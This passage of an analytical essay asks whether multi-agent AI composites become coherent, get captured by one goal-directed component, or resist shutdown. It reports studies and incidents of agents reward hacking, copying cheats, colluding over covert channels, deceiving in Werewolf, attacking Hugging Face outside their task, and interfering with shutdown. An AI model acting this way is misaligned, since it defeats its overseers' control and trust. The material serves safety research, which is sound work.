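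Developers will also remove only the faults they can see. They will soon add a ledger if a team of agents overspends its owner's money, but they may miss the fault when a team reports a document as missing that another agent had all along, because the team still delivers a finished report. Shekkizhar and colleagues found that the agents' overall scores counted such work as complete and did not reflect the failures of checking and coordination behind it.

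## Whether exploitation by rivals forces a composite to become coherent

Developers have little reason to look for a fault that costs them nothing, but rivals have good reason to look for one they can profit from. *Competitive exploitation* occurs when rivals profit from a system's inconsistent choices, which penalizes the inconsistency. Some writers on AI safety have argued that this penalty will push capable systems toward a single set of goals. If they are right, composites will become coherent even if nobody sets out to integrate them.

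### A money pump

Suppose the household-goods shop has warehouse space for one batch of stock, and its three components rank the options differently and decide by majority vote which batch to hold.

| Component | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demand forecaster | air fryers | blenders | coffee machines |
| Price setter | blenders | coffee machines | air fryers |
| Advertisement buyer | coffee machines | air fryers | blenders |

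Each ranking is consistent, but the majority's preferences are circular. The forecaster and the advertisement buyer prefer air fryers to blenders. The forecaster and the price setter prefer blenders to coffee machines. The price setter and the advertisement buyer prefer coffee machines to air fryers. This closely resembles the discursive dilemma, which involves yes-or-no judgments instead of rankings.

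The shop starts with coffee machines. A trader offers to swap them for blenders for a $10 fee, which is too small to change any component's vote, and the majority accepts. The trader then offers air fryers for the blenders, and coffee machines for the air fryers, for $10 each time, and the majority accepts both offers. The shop now has its coffee machines back but is $30 poorer, and ten rounds of these three trades would cost it $300.

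This is a *money pump*. Every component would rather have kept the coffee machines and the $30, and each voted against one of the three swaps. The kettle routine also loses money in a circle, but here the trader gains what the shop loses, so the trader will keep the circle going for as long as the shop allows it.

### From losses to a utility function

Any consistent ranking would keep the shop from paying to go in circles. *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* points out, using pizza toppings as an example, that three options can be ranked in at least six consistent ways. The threat of a money pump therefore gives the shop a reason to have a consistent ranking, but not to prefer one over another.

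Many writers have drawn the much stronger conclusion that capable systems will maximize expected utility. They reason that anyone can lead a system into a sure loss unless its choices maximize the expected value of some utility function, and that capable systems will avoid sure losses. They usually add that such systems will have the dangerous instrumental goals of the classic argument.

Thornley (2023), in *There are no coherence theorems*, argues that nobody has proved the first step. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem links four conditions on preferences to expected utility, but it doesn't involve sure losses. "Dutch book" arguments concern sure losses, but they only restrict an agent's beliefs. For example, a bookmaker can profit from someone who puts the chance of rain at 70% and the chance of no rain at 50%. The complete class theorem connects avoiding losses with maximizing expected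 utility, but only for agents whose preferences are already complete and transitive.

That leaves a separate money-pump argument for each condition, and these vary in strength. The trader's three swaps make a good case for transitivity. The closest equivalent for continuity shows only that an agent might pay a penny to avoid a terrible outcome, however unlikely, which may be odd but isn't a sure loss. Completeness matters most for composites, because a group can easily fail to rank two options when its members disagree about them.

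### Components with a veto

Suppose the shop changes its voting rule so that any component can veto a swap. With the rankings in the table, at least one component objects to each swap, so the shop keeps what it has and the trader earns nothing.

The protection also holds under other rankings. No component approves a swap that leaves it worse off, so after any series of approved swaps, each is at least as well off as at the start. Such a series therefore can't leave the shop with its original batch and less money, because every component that values money would be worse off.

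The shop now has *incomplete preferences*. It doesn't prefer air fryers to blenders or blenders to air fryers, but it isn't indifferent between them either. Thornley tests for the difference by slightly improving one option. If the shop were indifferent, it would trade its blenders for air fryers plus a dollar. The price setter vetoes even that trade, which shows that the shop has what Thornley calls a preferential gap.

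Wentworth (2019), in *Why Subagents?*, argued that such committees are a general alternative to the single agent with a utility function. Any system whose preferences over a finite set of options contain no cycles can be represented as a committee of utility maximizers that must agree unanimously to any change. Wentworth's main example was a financial market. Traders don't accept deals that make them worse off, and markets are famously hard to exploit, yet a market generally has no utility function. Its behavior depends on how wealth is distributed among the traders, which depends on their past trades, so two markets can reach the same prices and still hold different portfolios.

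This result is useful to the skeptics because it describes a composite that a trader cannot exploit, and which therefore faces no pressure, at least from money pumps, to adopt a unified goal.

### What a veto costs

Wentworth later changed his mind. In *Why Not Subagents?* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2023), he and David Lorell argue that a committee with vetoes misses gains that all its members would welcome, and that the members can recover them by making contracts with one another. They credit the core of the argument to a colleague, Nate.

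In their example, John and David share a pizza and must agree to any change of topping. Three of the toppings are enough to show the problem.

| Topping | David's utility | John's utility |
|---|---|---|
| Mushroom | 1 | 2 |
| Pepperoni | 2 | 3 |
| Anchovy | 3 | 1 |

John and David both prefer pepperoni to mushroom. But John vetoes any change from mushroom to anchovy, and David vetoes any change from anchovy to pepperoni. Suppose half the time they start with mushroom and someone offers them anchovy, and the other half they start with anchovy and someone offers them pepperoni. With these vetoes they never trade, so David's expected utility is 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 3 = 2 and John's is 0.5 × 2 + 0.5 × 1 = 1.5.

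If each gives up his veto, they get anchovy half the time and pepperoni the other half. David's expected utility rises to 2.5 and John's to 2. They now act on a complete ranking, with pepperoni first, anchovy second and mushroom last, so a utility function describes the pair.

The bargain fails if the offers are lopsided. Suppose they start with mushroom only 20% of the time and with anchovy 80% of the time. Without a contract, David expects 2.6 and John 1.2. If both give up their vetoes, John gets 2.6 but David gets only 2.2, so David refuses. Wentworth and Lorell solve this by randomizing. If David gives up his veto with probability 1/4, the pair still ends up with anchovy 80% of the time, but gets pepperoni instead of mushroom the other 20%. David then expects 2.8 and John 1.4, so both gain.

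Wentworth and Lorell conclude that a group of utility maximizers has an incentive to form contracts until it acts as a single utility maximizer. They acknowledge that the argument rests on weak assumptions. It assumes that the members ignore the future when they trade but consider it when they sign the contract, that they agree on which offers are likely, and that the bargaining doesn't break down.

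Losing money is also different from failing to make it. In *A stylized dialogue on John Wentworth's claims about markets*, one character expects competent participants to stop passing up guaranteed gains. The other replies that real systems often avoid money pumps but much more rarely take every guaranteed gain. This matters here because a rival can't collect what a committee merely fails to earn. Wentworth and Lorell suggest that someone might earn a commission by arranging the missing contract, but that broker would be helping the components integrate, not exploiting them.

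### Remembering what one has given up

Thornley had already described a less demanding defense than completing one's preferences. Suppose a system doesn't rank air fryers against blenders, even when the air fryers lose $10 in value. If it can choose freely between options it doesn't rank, it might swap its air fryers for blenders and then swap the blenders for the same air fryers minus $10, leaving it strictly worse off than when it started.

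Nothing in its preferences forces it to make both swaps, though. Thornley proposes that the system never choose an option it ranks strictly below one it has already turned down. Having given up the air fryers, it would refuse to take them back at a loss of $10. If its strict preferences are transitive and it can foresee the offers, this rule never requires it to act against a preference. The system has to remember past offers, but it doesn't need to decide whether air fryers are better than blenders.

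A system that follows the rule can also capture the gain in the pizza example. If it is free to move between unranked options, it can go from mushroom to anchovy and then to pepperoni, and the rule stops it from going back to mushroom. So John and David miss the gain because of their vetoes, not because of the gaps in their joint ranking. *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* (2023) defends a similar conclusion with formal theorems. It rejects Wentworth and Lorell's claim that agents with incomplete preferences must play strictly dominated strategies, meaning strategies that some alternative beats outright.

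This is a good reply for a single agent designed with gaps in its preferences, but it's less reassuring about composites, whose gaps often come from components that block one another. Such a composite has to remove some vetoes before it can follow Thornley's rule, and its components then face much the same bargain as John and David.

### Partners with different beliefs

Even components that bargain successfully may not end up with one fixed set of goals. In the merger Wei Dai described, two AIs build a third that maximizes a weighted average of their utilities. Critch (2017), in *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning*, showed that fixed weights are generally the wrong choice if the parties have different beliefs.

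In Critch's example, Alice and Bob own a robot that will divide a cake. Each gets a utility of 30 from a whole cake, 20 from half and 0 from none. Alice is 90% sure that the cake will look red to the robot's sensors, while Bob is 90% sure that it will look green. An even split gives each of them 20. But if the robot gives Alice the whole cake when it looks red and Bob the whole cake when it looks green, each expects 0.9 × 30 = 27.

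A robot with fixed weights can't carry out this policy. If Alice's weight is *r* and Bob's is 1 − *r*, giving Alice the cake scores 30*r*, giving it to Bob scores 30(1 − *r*), and splitting it scores 20. The color doesn't affect any of these scores, so the robot has no reason to do one thing for red and another for green. Critch proved that the best joint policies instead change each party's weight in proportion to how well that party predicted what the machine observed:

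new weight of party i ∝ wᵢ × Pᵢ(observations, given the machine's actions)

If Alice and Bob start with weights of 0.5 and the cake looks red, Alice's weight becomes 0.45 and Bob's 0.05, or 0.9 and 0.1 after rescaling. Giving Alice the whole cake now scores 27, compared with 20 for splitting it.

If the shop's components merged on these terms, the merged system would gradually favor the goals of whichever component had forecast best. Its priorities would drift, although under a policy chosen at the start. So a composite can take every gain its components see in advance and still fail to pursue one stable set of goals. The effect disappears if the parties share beliefs, which may be common among components with the same data. Critch also assumes that each party knows the other's beliefs and has chosen not to adopt them.

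### Coherent choices without a goal

In *Coherence arguments do not entail goal-directed behavior*, Shah (2018) argues that even if a composite comes to maximize some utility function, this alone tells us almost nothing about what it will do, because some utility function fits any behavior, including the kettle routine. Even a robot that only twitches maximizes one, and nobody can pump money out of it, yet it isn't trying to achieve anything. Shah accepts that people may well build systems with goals, but that is a prediction about people that the mathematics of utility doesn't establish.

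Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, replies that Shah addresses what is possible, whereas the worry is about what is likely. A system may look consistent from outside and still have conflicting preferences inside. Grace compares two parked cars. The couple in one are happy to sit there, while the couple in the other can't agree whether to climb a mountain or swim in the sea. The second car is more likely to drive off because the couple in it have a conflict to resolve.

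Grace identifies three ways pressure for coherence could act. A system may correct its own conflicting preferences, its makers may correct them, or more coherent systems may outcompete it. Grace expects the corrected system to resemble the old one with less waste. If the number of blue balls a creature will trade for a red ball varies between 10 and 15, it will probably settle on about 12 rather than acquire an unrelated goal. Because it wastes less, the corrected system will usually also be better at pursuing its goals.

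This argument applies better to composites than to single models. It is often unclear what would count as a conflict of preferences inside one neural network, but the shop's components have separate metrics that anyone can read. Grace's account also limits the conclusion, because correcting the waste would make the shop sell household goods more efficiently but would not give it goals about profits ten years from now. Grace doesn't claim to know how strong the pressure toward coherence is, and notes that hundreds of thousands of years have not made humans coherent.

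A system may also be able to care about more than results and stay competitive. *Decision theory doesn't prove that useful strong AIs will doom us all* (2026) argues that an agent's utility function can cover its actions as well as the resources it ends up with, and that such agents can in theory be as competitive as pure profit maximizers. For instance, a price setter could put a high value on obeying a stop order and otherwise set prices as a profit maximizer would. Rivals could gain from that preference only if they could get stop orders issued.

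### How hard competition presses

A money pump requires an unusual trader, one who knows how the shop's components vote, owns the right goods, and can keep making offers without anyone at the shop noticing that the coffee machines have come back. Company boards often decide by majority vote, so their preferences can also be cyclic, but this doesn't seem to be a common cause of business failure.

People usually exploit one another by lying, making threats or knowing more about what they are selling, and consistent preferences do not protect against any of these. In 2025, when Anthropic let a Claude model run a small shop in its office, employees talked it into discounts and some free goods. A perfectly consistent ranking of products would not have helped, because the employees were influencing the model's judgment of particular requests. A developer with limited time might do better to improve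 that judgment than to remove every cycle from the system's preferences.

Consistency also requires a lot of computation. Calculating expected utilities over detailed descriptions of the world quickly becomes infeasible, so any real system has to take shortcuts, which may conflict in some situations. A developer can reasonably aim only for consistency in the situations the system is likely to face, especially those in which someone is trying to exploit it.

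Competition might still produce coherent systems by eliminating inconsistent ones, whatever their developers intend. The economist Armen Alchian gave the classic version of this argument for firms in 1950. Markets select firms by the profits they actually make, so the survivors may look as if they had maximized profits even if they were following habits or guessing. But in Alchian's account, a firm only has to make a profit to survive, not the largest possible profit, and luck may be enough.

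Measurements of firms suggest that competition allows much less productive ones to survive. The economist Chad Syverson found that within a typical narrowly defined US manufacturing industry, a plant at the 90th percentile of productivity makes almost twice as much from the same inputs as one at the 10th percentile. If firms can survive with a disadvantage that large, a shop with healthy profits can survive losing $300 to a trader. This is only indirect evidence, because productivity isn't the same as coherence. Competition may also be harsher for AI composites, because copying a rival's software is much easier than copying how a factory is managed.

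### Preferences in larger models

Single models may be becoming more coherent without any rival to exploit them. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, asked 23 language models to choose between pairs drawn from 500 described outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the right to own property. The models had to answer "A" or "B". The researchers repeated each comparison with the order reversed and fitted a utility to every outcome, treating it as a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ²:

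P(model prefers x to y) = Φ((μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²))

Φ converts a distance on the standard bell curve into a probability. If two outcomes have means of 1.0 and 0.4 and variances of 0.18 each, the fraction is 0.6/0.6 = 1, and the model should choose the first outcome about 84% of the time.

The better this equation fits a model's answers, the more coherent its preferences are, and the fit improved steadily with scale. Cycles like the shop's became rare. Random choices would produce them in a quarter of all triples, but the largest models produced them in fewer than 1%. Larger models also came closer to valuing a gamble at the average utility of its outcomes. When the researchers asked open-ended questions, such as which painting to save from a fire, the largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60% of the time.

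This is substantial evidence that the models available in early 2025 had orderly preferences when asked in this way, but the method can't show that those preferences are complete. A model that must answer "A" or "B" has no way to decline, so a preferential gap may look like indifference or even a preference. Mazeika and colleagues treat decisiveness as a sign of completeness. Thornley's test would instead require adding small bonuses to the outcomes and checking whether the answers change.

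The answers may also not hold for other kinds of question. GPT-4o's choices implied that it would trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life, yet Mazeika and colleagues note that the model may deny such a preference if asked directly. A trader who can choose how to phrase an offer might profit from that difference.

Another of the paper's findings suggests a possible money pump. GPT-4o's choices between money now and money later closely fitted a hyperbolic curve, in which the value of a payment in *n* months is its amount divided by 1 + *kn*. If *k* is 0.5, $130 in 13 months is worth $17.33 today and $100 in 12 months is worth $14.29, so the model would pay a small fee to wait for the larger sum. If it applied the same curve a year later, the $100 would be worth $100 and the $130, still a month away, would be worth only $86.67, so it would pay a second fee to switch back. Larger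 models fitted the hyperbolic curve better. Mazeika and colleagues take this to mean that larger models place considerable weight on the future, but it also suggests that their preferences may be inconsistent over time.

The result most relevant to composites is that models' utilities became more alike as the models got larger, which Mazeika and colleagues tentatively attribute to overlapping training data. The shop's majority vote runs in a circle only because its components rank the three batches so differently. If three large models mostly share one ranking, their majority vote will seldom run in a circle, and the composite will be hard to money-pump even if its components haven't integrated at all. Developers can make the rankings diverge by giving the models different metrics or instructions, as the shop's owner did by buying three tools from three vendors.

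### Fixing a leak and acquiring a goal

If the owner discovers the trader's $30 rounds, one remedy is to score all three components on total profit. A much easier one is to forbid the shop to pay for a batch it has already traded away. Starting with coffee machines, the shop would still pay $10 for blenders and another $10 for air fryers, but would then refuse to buy the coffee machines back. With *n* kinds of stock and a fee of $10, the trader can collect at most $10 × (*n* − 1).

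The rule limits the losses, but it doesn't give the shop a goal or reduce the disagreement among its components. A shop that starts with coffee machines ends up with air fryers, one that starts with air fryers ends up with blenders, and one that starts with blenders ends up with coffee machines. The final choice depends entirely on the starting batch, so no ranking of the three batches explains all three results.

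Owners will usually try a cheap repair first, such as a rule for the components in conflict, which favors the skeptics. But these rules add up as a composite grows, because three components form only three pairs that could conflict, while 100 components form 4,950. At some point it may be cheaper to give every component the same objective than to keep writing rules. Exploitation would then have helped unify the composite, although the objective would come from the owner and might cover only this quarter's profit.

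Exploitation also puts more pressure on some preferences than on others. A trader can take money from a system that values money inconsistently, but can't easily profit from one with confused views about honesty or its own shutdown. Grace suggests that competition probably favors coherence about the resources a system needs to survive, even in systems with no real preferences. Here, competitive pressure comes closest to producing the dangerous resource-seeking predicted in the classic argument. However, a composite can keep careful accounts of its money without trying to accumulate as much as possible.

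Researchers could test whether agents that learn to avoid one losing cycle of swaps also avoid others. They could give three agents conflicting metrics, let them vote on swaps that each carry a small fee, and allow them to change their own procedures after each loss. Once the agents had stopped one cycle, the researchers would offer another with different goods, and then one with delayed payments. If the agents had only blocked the first cycle, each new one would cost them money. If they had adopted a common objective, they should refuse the new cycles from the start and begin to accept swaps that one of them dislikes when the group as a whole gains.

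## Whether one goal-directed component can take over the whole

A composite could end up with one goal even if its owner never gives the components a common objective. If one component has a definite goal and some means of directing the others, they can end up working toward that goal while keeping their own metrics. In *capture*, one goal-directed component comes to steer the whole composite. This would give a system like the household-goods shop a planner with a represented goal, which the ink strategy lacked.

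In a captured shop, the forecasts and prices would all serve one component's goal, such as the advertisement buyer's revenue per advertising dollar. Other failures are easy to mistake for this. Suppose the shop's orchestrator accepts any forecast that comes with a confident summary, and the demand forecaster starts writing such summaries without doing the work. If the other components copy this, a bad habit has spread, but its spread doesn't advance the forecaster's goal. Or suppose the owner adds a checker that must approve every promotion, and it rejects nearly all of them. The shop then stops serving its original purpose without pursuing a new one.

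One way to tell these apart is to change the suspected component's goal. If the advertisement buyer were instead scored on the number of new customers, a captured shop would change its prices and forecasts to serve that metric, while a bad habit would continue unchanged. An orchestrator steers the other components by design, so the test for it is whether it still steers them toward the owner's goal.

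### Routes to control

A goal-directed component can take over most directly by controlling which component does which task. The orchestrator in *E³-Orch* chooses the next milestone, divides it into subtasks, picks an agent for each, combines the results and decides when to stop. If the shop's orchestrator favored sales over profit, it could avoid assigning any agent to calculate profit margins, without having to persuade the other components of anything.

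Control over what others see works in a similar way. In the design *ODSA* (2026) describes, only the orchestrator has a memory. The workers are fresh calls to the same model, and each receives only the problem and its instruction, so no worker can detect that the orchestrator has passed over a better solution. *Invisible Orchestrators Suppress Protective Behavior and Dissociate Power-Holders* (2026) reports that in most deployed systems, workers and users typically don't know that an orchestrator exists, and that it can filter or edit messages without attribution. An orchestrator in the shop could pass on good sales news and withhold the bad, and the price setter would still respond as its developer intended.

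Components that communicate as equals can also persuade one another, and training may make this easier. In *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, Anderson (2026) reports that OpenAI believes training models to work under an orchestrator helped make its agents defer to one another during a hacking incident in July.

Finally, a component can steer the whole without authority or persuasion if it is the only one with a consistent preference. Suppose the shop's three components vote on which of two packaging suppliers to use. The choice doesn't affect the goals of the forecaster or the price setter, so each votes at random, while the advertisement buyer always votes for the supplier with the prettier boxes. The advertisement buyer loses only if both of the others vote against it, so it wins 1 − 0.5² = 75% of the time. If the other two abstain, it always wins.

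The weak goals that skeptics regard as a protection may also make a composite easier for one goal-directed component to capture. But that component loses its advantage when the other components have something at stake. If the prettier boxes cut into profit, the price setter will start voting against them.

### Ngo's overseer

In his argument about control, Ngo grants Drexler's premise that AI could consist of bounded services, but argues that making them work together on new tasks seems to require a broad understanding of the world. Developers would therefore probably train an overseer on long, complex tasks to coordinate the services.

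If the overseer had a goal of its own, it could use the services to pursue that goal. The proposal assumes that some combination of services can do almost any complex task, which would include many tasks the owner never wanted. The limits on each service offer little protection, because a program that only calculates prices will calculate them for whatever plan the overseer has.

Shah replied that developers could build the overseer itself from bounded services. For example, one might propose plans, another estimate their costs, and a third assign the work. People could also restrict the information each service received, though Shah conceded that a service with long-term goals would still be dangerous. Whether a divided overseer could compete with an undivided one depends on how well its work can be split into separate tasks, which is also the central question in their wider disagreement.

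Current designs divide the overseer's job only slightly. *E³-Orch* leaves all of it to one trained model. In *ODSA*, the orchestrator never writes solutions, and the verifier sees only the problem and the proposed answer, which limits what the orchestrator can covertly add to the result. But the orchestrator still decides what to try and when to stop. In both designs, the orchestrator's work ends after it answers a single query. These orchestrators have the wide control that Ngo described but not the long time horizon, though an owner could give them one by asking them to make a profit over a year.

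### Drexler on collusion

Dividing an overseer helps only if its parts don't secretly cooperate against the owner. In section 20 of his report, Drexler argues that such collusion is fragile. He considers superintelligent question-answering systems that might give deceptive answers to pursue undesirable aims of their own. He argues that collusion becomes harder as the systems become more numerous and more diverse in their abilities, knowledge, situations and roles.

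Drexler's stronger point is that designers would want most of these conditions anyway. Getting proposals from several different systems will usually produce a better answer, and critics improve it further. A fixed system with no memory of earlier problems treats each as a single decision, so it can't develop an understanding with another system over time. Designers would also naturally give a system only the information its task requires. Teams of copies of one model meet these conditions much less well.

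| Condition that disrupts collusion | Drexler's design | Team of copies |
|---|---|---|
| Many systems, any of which can expose the others | Numerous proposers and critics | Numerous agents, which may all react alike |
| Diverse origins | Different systems with different histories | One set of parameters, though instructions can differ |
| Differing information | Each system gets what its task requires | Often shared files and messages |
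| No memory between tasks | Each problem is a fresh decision | Parameters stay fixed, but notes and files can remain |
| Rivals that gain by exposing faults | Critics and proposers have opposed objectives | Often one reward for the whole team |

Adding more critics helps little if they all tend to miss the same errors. If each critic has a 20% chance of exposing a false answer, ten independent critics will all miss it 0.8¹⁰ ≈ 11% of the time. Ten copies that always react alike will miss it 80% of the time, the same as a single critic.

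Drexler also considers a worst case, in which superintelligent systems infer one another's existence and all reason their way to colluding. He replies that such systems would also infer that critics unlike themselves exist, and would recognize that collusion is risky or infeasible. This reply doesn't work if the system and its critic are copies, because the system can consider what it would do in the critic's place and make a good guess about whether the critic will expose it.

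The argument also assumes that developers can control what information reaches each system, which has proved difficult in practice. Anderson describes tests by the UK AI Security Institute in which copies of Anthropic's Mythos 5 used public code repositories to coordinate with agents in other test runs. The repositories let the agents communicate and store information in ways their developers hadn't intended.

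A secret channel alone doesn't guarantee collusion. *Colosseum* (2026) gave pairs of agents one without telling them to collude, and larger models tended to collude less in their actions than smaller ones. A follow-up with GPT-4.1 mini found some unprompted collusion, but the researchers had picked that model because it had already shown a large effect, and they call the result exploratory.

Drexler's argument is therefore strong for systems built to his specification but weak for most current AI teams. Developers could partly fix this with little effort by using a different model as the critic and rewarding it separately. Anderson similarly recommends that monitors come from a different model family than the agents they watch, because copies of the same model are likely to go wrong in the same situations.

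### How cheating spreads

In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) studied whether one agent's misbehavior spreads to others. Reward hacking means getting a passing score by exploiting a flaw in the grading. Vaid ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents after fixing the designs and predictions. Each agent received a programming problem with one faulty test that correct code would fail. The instructions forbade cheating on the tests and told agents to report any task they couldn't complete.

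When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. Vaid then put agents in teams with a shared record of their teammates' code, and the software labeled each submission in the record as accepted or rejected. Of the agents that saw a cheating submission labeled as accepted, 94% cheated too, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

The label strongly affected how often agents copied the cheat. Adding one line to say that an audit had reversed the acceptance cut copying from 96% to 68%. But even when an AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, 59 of the 172 agents that then saw them still cheated. Agents apparently learned from the record how to cheat, as well as that cheating was allowed.

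Agents were no more likely to cheat when the cheater recommended its approach in the team chat (53 of 84) than when it stayed silent (54 of 84). A warning from an honest agent cut the number who cheated to 18. Warnings were much less effective once the system had accepted the cheat, and 82% of agents then cheated despite being warned.

Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents and planted one cheater in each network. Every agent could see the code of six neighbors, without labels. Where the honest agents gave no warnings, the share of cheaters rose from 11% to 30% over three rounds. Only 2% of agents cheated when none of their neighbors did, compared with 44% when at least one did. Yet when the same networks moved on to a second problem, all 3,055 agents followed the rule.

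These experiments are strong evidence that a habit can spread from one agent to many, at least among models prone to it. Most of them used a single OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Luna, and Claude Opus 5.5 never copied the cheat. They aren't evidence of capture, though, because the planted cheater had no further goal for the others to serve, and each agent that copied it was still trying to pass its own test.

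A swarm of 100 DeepMind agents working on mathematical proofs showed the same pattern in a less controlled setting. According to The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway*, one agent found a flaw in the grader, and the platform automatically added that agent's fake proofs to a library that all the agents used. The technology site tbreak reports that the swarm then "solved" its remaining 34 problems in 27 minutes. About 24% of the agents objected, for example by auditing the fake proofs or warning their peers, but they had no way to stop the proofs from spreading.

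### One player with a different goal

A component can also ruin a group's work without other components copying it. *Learning to Steer LLM Agents and Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes a common case, in which a verifier puts its own role above the team's task and rejects results that are good enough, so the team may never finish.

Fauchard, Carichon and colleagues (2026), in *Even More Deception*, varied one agent's goal in the party game Werewolf. Two of the eight players are secretly werewolves, who eliminate someone each night. The other six, the village team, try to vote the werewolves out by day. The village team includes a Seer, who can learn one player's role each night, and a Doctor, who can protect one player. The chosen player pursued its team's victory, its own survival or its team's defeat. The researchers tested four models and ran 30 games for each combination of model, role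 and goal.

When everyone played normally, the village won about 71% of games. One villager-side player that cared only about surviving lowered this by an average of 14 percentage points, though the drop was statistically significant in just one of 12 combinations of model and role. A player that wanted its own team to lose lowered the win rate significantly in all 12. Private information made a hostile component much more powerful, and the worst case was a treacherous Seer, which lowered the village's win rate by 57 points with one of the models.

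The other players hardly noticed. The agents' private reasoning clearly varied with their goals, but their public statements overlapped heavily. Their teammates voted against them about as often as before. When the researchers explained that a player might have a different goal and asked whether anyone did, the others answered "none" more than 90% of the time.

However, the Seers' public statements showed some signs of their changed goals. Fauchard and colleagues roughly counted set phrases and found that Seers revealed their role in 36% of their statements under normal goals, but in only 20% when they cared about survival and 22% when they wanted to lose. An overseer comparing many games could detect that difference even if the players in a single game could not.

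The survival-minded players are a clear case of a group losing its purpose without any one member taking it over. With Qwen 3.5, Doctors with this goal used their protection on themselves 38% of the time, up from 6%. Across the experiment, players that put survival first didn't survive significantly more often, and their teams did worse.

The treacherous Seer comes closer to taking over the whole group, since it often got the village to vote for the outcome it wanted. But two werewolves were already working for that outcome, and the Seer only had to make its team fail. Getting a team to build something new would be much harder than getting it to vote out the wrong player.

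### Committed minorities

A few stubborn agents can also change what a whole population does. Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024), in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, used the matching game that Flint et al. later scaled up, in which two agents earn points by choosing the same name. Each experiment started with 24 or 48 agents that had all settled on one of two names. The researchers then added agents that always gave the other name and looked for the share needed to convert everyone.

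Experiments with people had suggested a threshold of about 25%, and theoretical models had suggested a range of 10% to 40%. The language models' thresholds varied far more, from 2% (one agent in a population of 48) with Llama 3 70B to 67% with Llama 2 70B.

The threshold depended heavily on which convention the committed agents were trying to overturn. Each model's populations favored one of the names, and overturning the favored name took more committed agents than overturning the other. Populations of Llama 3.1 abandoned the less favored name even with no committed agents.

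The minority steered the group in this game, but the other agents had no stake in the choice because both names earned the same points. The choice resembles the vote on packaging suppliers. The experiment doesn't show that a committed agent could make others accept a worse result. The committed agents also followed a fixed rule rather than planning for a goal.

### The closest real case

The hacking incident at OpenAI is the nearest thing to capture outside a game. In July 2026, OpenAI ran tens of thousands of supposedly isolated agents on computer-security tests. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, found that about 1,200 agents set up and used an unsanctioned message board. Many had accidentally received impossible tasks and were looking for other ways to get a passing score. About 700 joined an attack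 on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, mainly to learn how the scoring worked.

One agent became an important coordinator that controlled some of the work and gained some influence by persuasion. While active, it sent about 10% of all the assignments on the board, and the agents that accepted them often delegated parts to others. Of 30 agents the investigators picked at random, 9 had received work that originated with it. It also appointed recruiters, who persuaded agents with little budget left to run experiments even though this put the agents' own tasks at risk of failure.

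Even so, the swarm probably didn't depend on the coordinator's goal. Many agents were already pursuing the same projects before it assigned them, because they too wanted to fool the scorer. Other agents led the attack on Hugging Face. More than 90% of the 533 agents active on the board during the attack joined in, although they recognized that it was unethical and outside their task. Wijk and colleagues attribute this to the agents' belief that the attack would help the shared research, and to their general inclination to help their peers. There is no evidence in the record that hundreds of agents would have followed the coordinator if it had switched to a goal that only it held.

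Anderson nevertheless expects such groups to drift toward more ambitious goals. An agent with an ambitious goal needs more resources than it has, so it is more likely to get stuck and look for helpers. If agents in a swarm sometimes acquire new goals, ambitious goals should also spread most, because they give an agent more reason to seek influence. The incident fits the claim about looking for helpers, since agents mostly looked for others after getting stuck. It doesn't support the claim that ambitious goals spread, because according to Anderson the swarm stayed focused on getting the answers to its tests, even after it had gained access to another company's systems.

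## Whether a composite can persist and protect itself without a central goal

A composite can last even if none of its components has a reason to keep itself or the others running. Skeptics of the classic argument expect a composite to be easy to stop if no component takes over, because they think a component with a narrow task has no such reason. They may be right about each component.

### Why a bounded service would not seek survival

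Drexler argues that a system with a task of limited scope and duration gains nothing overall by pursuing survival or resources, because the effort would only slow it down. Suppose the household-goods shop's price setter has one second of computing time per price. If it uses a tenth of that second working out how to avoid being replaced, its prices get slightly worse, and training on price quality will favor a version that uses the whole second on pricing.

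Drexler also thinks that writers on AI have carried over from biology the assumption that a system has to exist continuously. An animal does, because it can't resume after it dies. He lists continuous existence as optional for engineered systems, which people can start when there is work and stop when there isn't. A translation program, for example, doesn't need to run between sentences.

This is a good argument about the motives of components, but the second point also implies that software is harder to get rid of. If a program can stop without loss, stopping it doesn't destroy it, and anyone who has the file can start it again.

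### Instrumental goals without a planner

In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, Thorstad (2026) argues that the classic argument for expecting agents to resist shutdown needs further assumptions. An agent may have several goals, including respect for what people want, and survival can serve one of them while damaging another. To support fears of an existential catastrophe, the argument must also hold when the agent's own actions would cause one, but a catastrophe would defeat many of the goals an agent might have.

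A composite's system-level goal, such as the shop's ink strategy, may also have no planner behind it. A theorem by Thornley, which Thorstad reviews, shows how much structure the argument depends on. It concerns an agent that can leave a shutdown button alone, press it, or make it less likely that someone else will. Suppose a planner for the whole shop expects a profit of $100 if the shop keeps running and nothing if someone presses the button. The chance of a press is 50%, or 10% if the planner interferes, so leaving the button alone gives an expected profit of $50 and interfering gives $90. Thornley proves that an agent that prefers the outcome without a press will reliably interfere if its preferences are transitive, it doesn't mind the interference itself, and it meets several other conditions. The theorem doesn't apply to a shop whose components' votes produce circular preferences, because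 those preferences aren't transitive. Such a shop could still be hard to stop, since a system can resist shutdown for reasons the theorem doesn't cover.

Drexler expects the subgoals on Bostrom's list to appear across an economy of AI services as "tropisms", a word biologists use for responses such as a plant's growth toward light. Each comes from local incentives. Self-driving cars avoid destroying themselves because crashes are bad for business. Security software protects other programs from tampering, which keeps their functions intact. Services acquire resources from paying customers, or sometimes through fraud. Drexler points out that the global economy already pursues all these subgoals, but denies that this gives it a will.

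The difference matters because a planner can respond to obstacles it has never met, while a tropism works only against the kinds of threat that produced it. The shop's watchdog script restarts the price setter whenever it stops, but doesn't stop the owner from deleting the script itself.

### Redundancy

A composite with many interchangeable parts changes little when it loses one. Suppose 20 copies of a price setter run on different machines, and the owner has a 90% chance of finding and stopping each copy. The chance that at least one keeps running is

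1 − 0.9²⁰ ≈ 0.88

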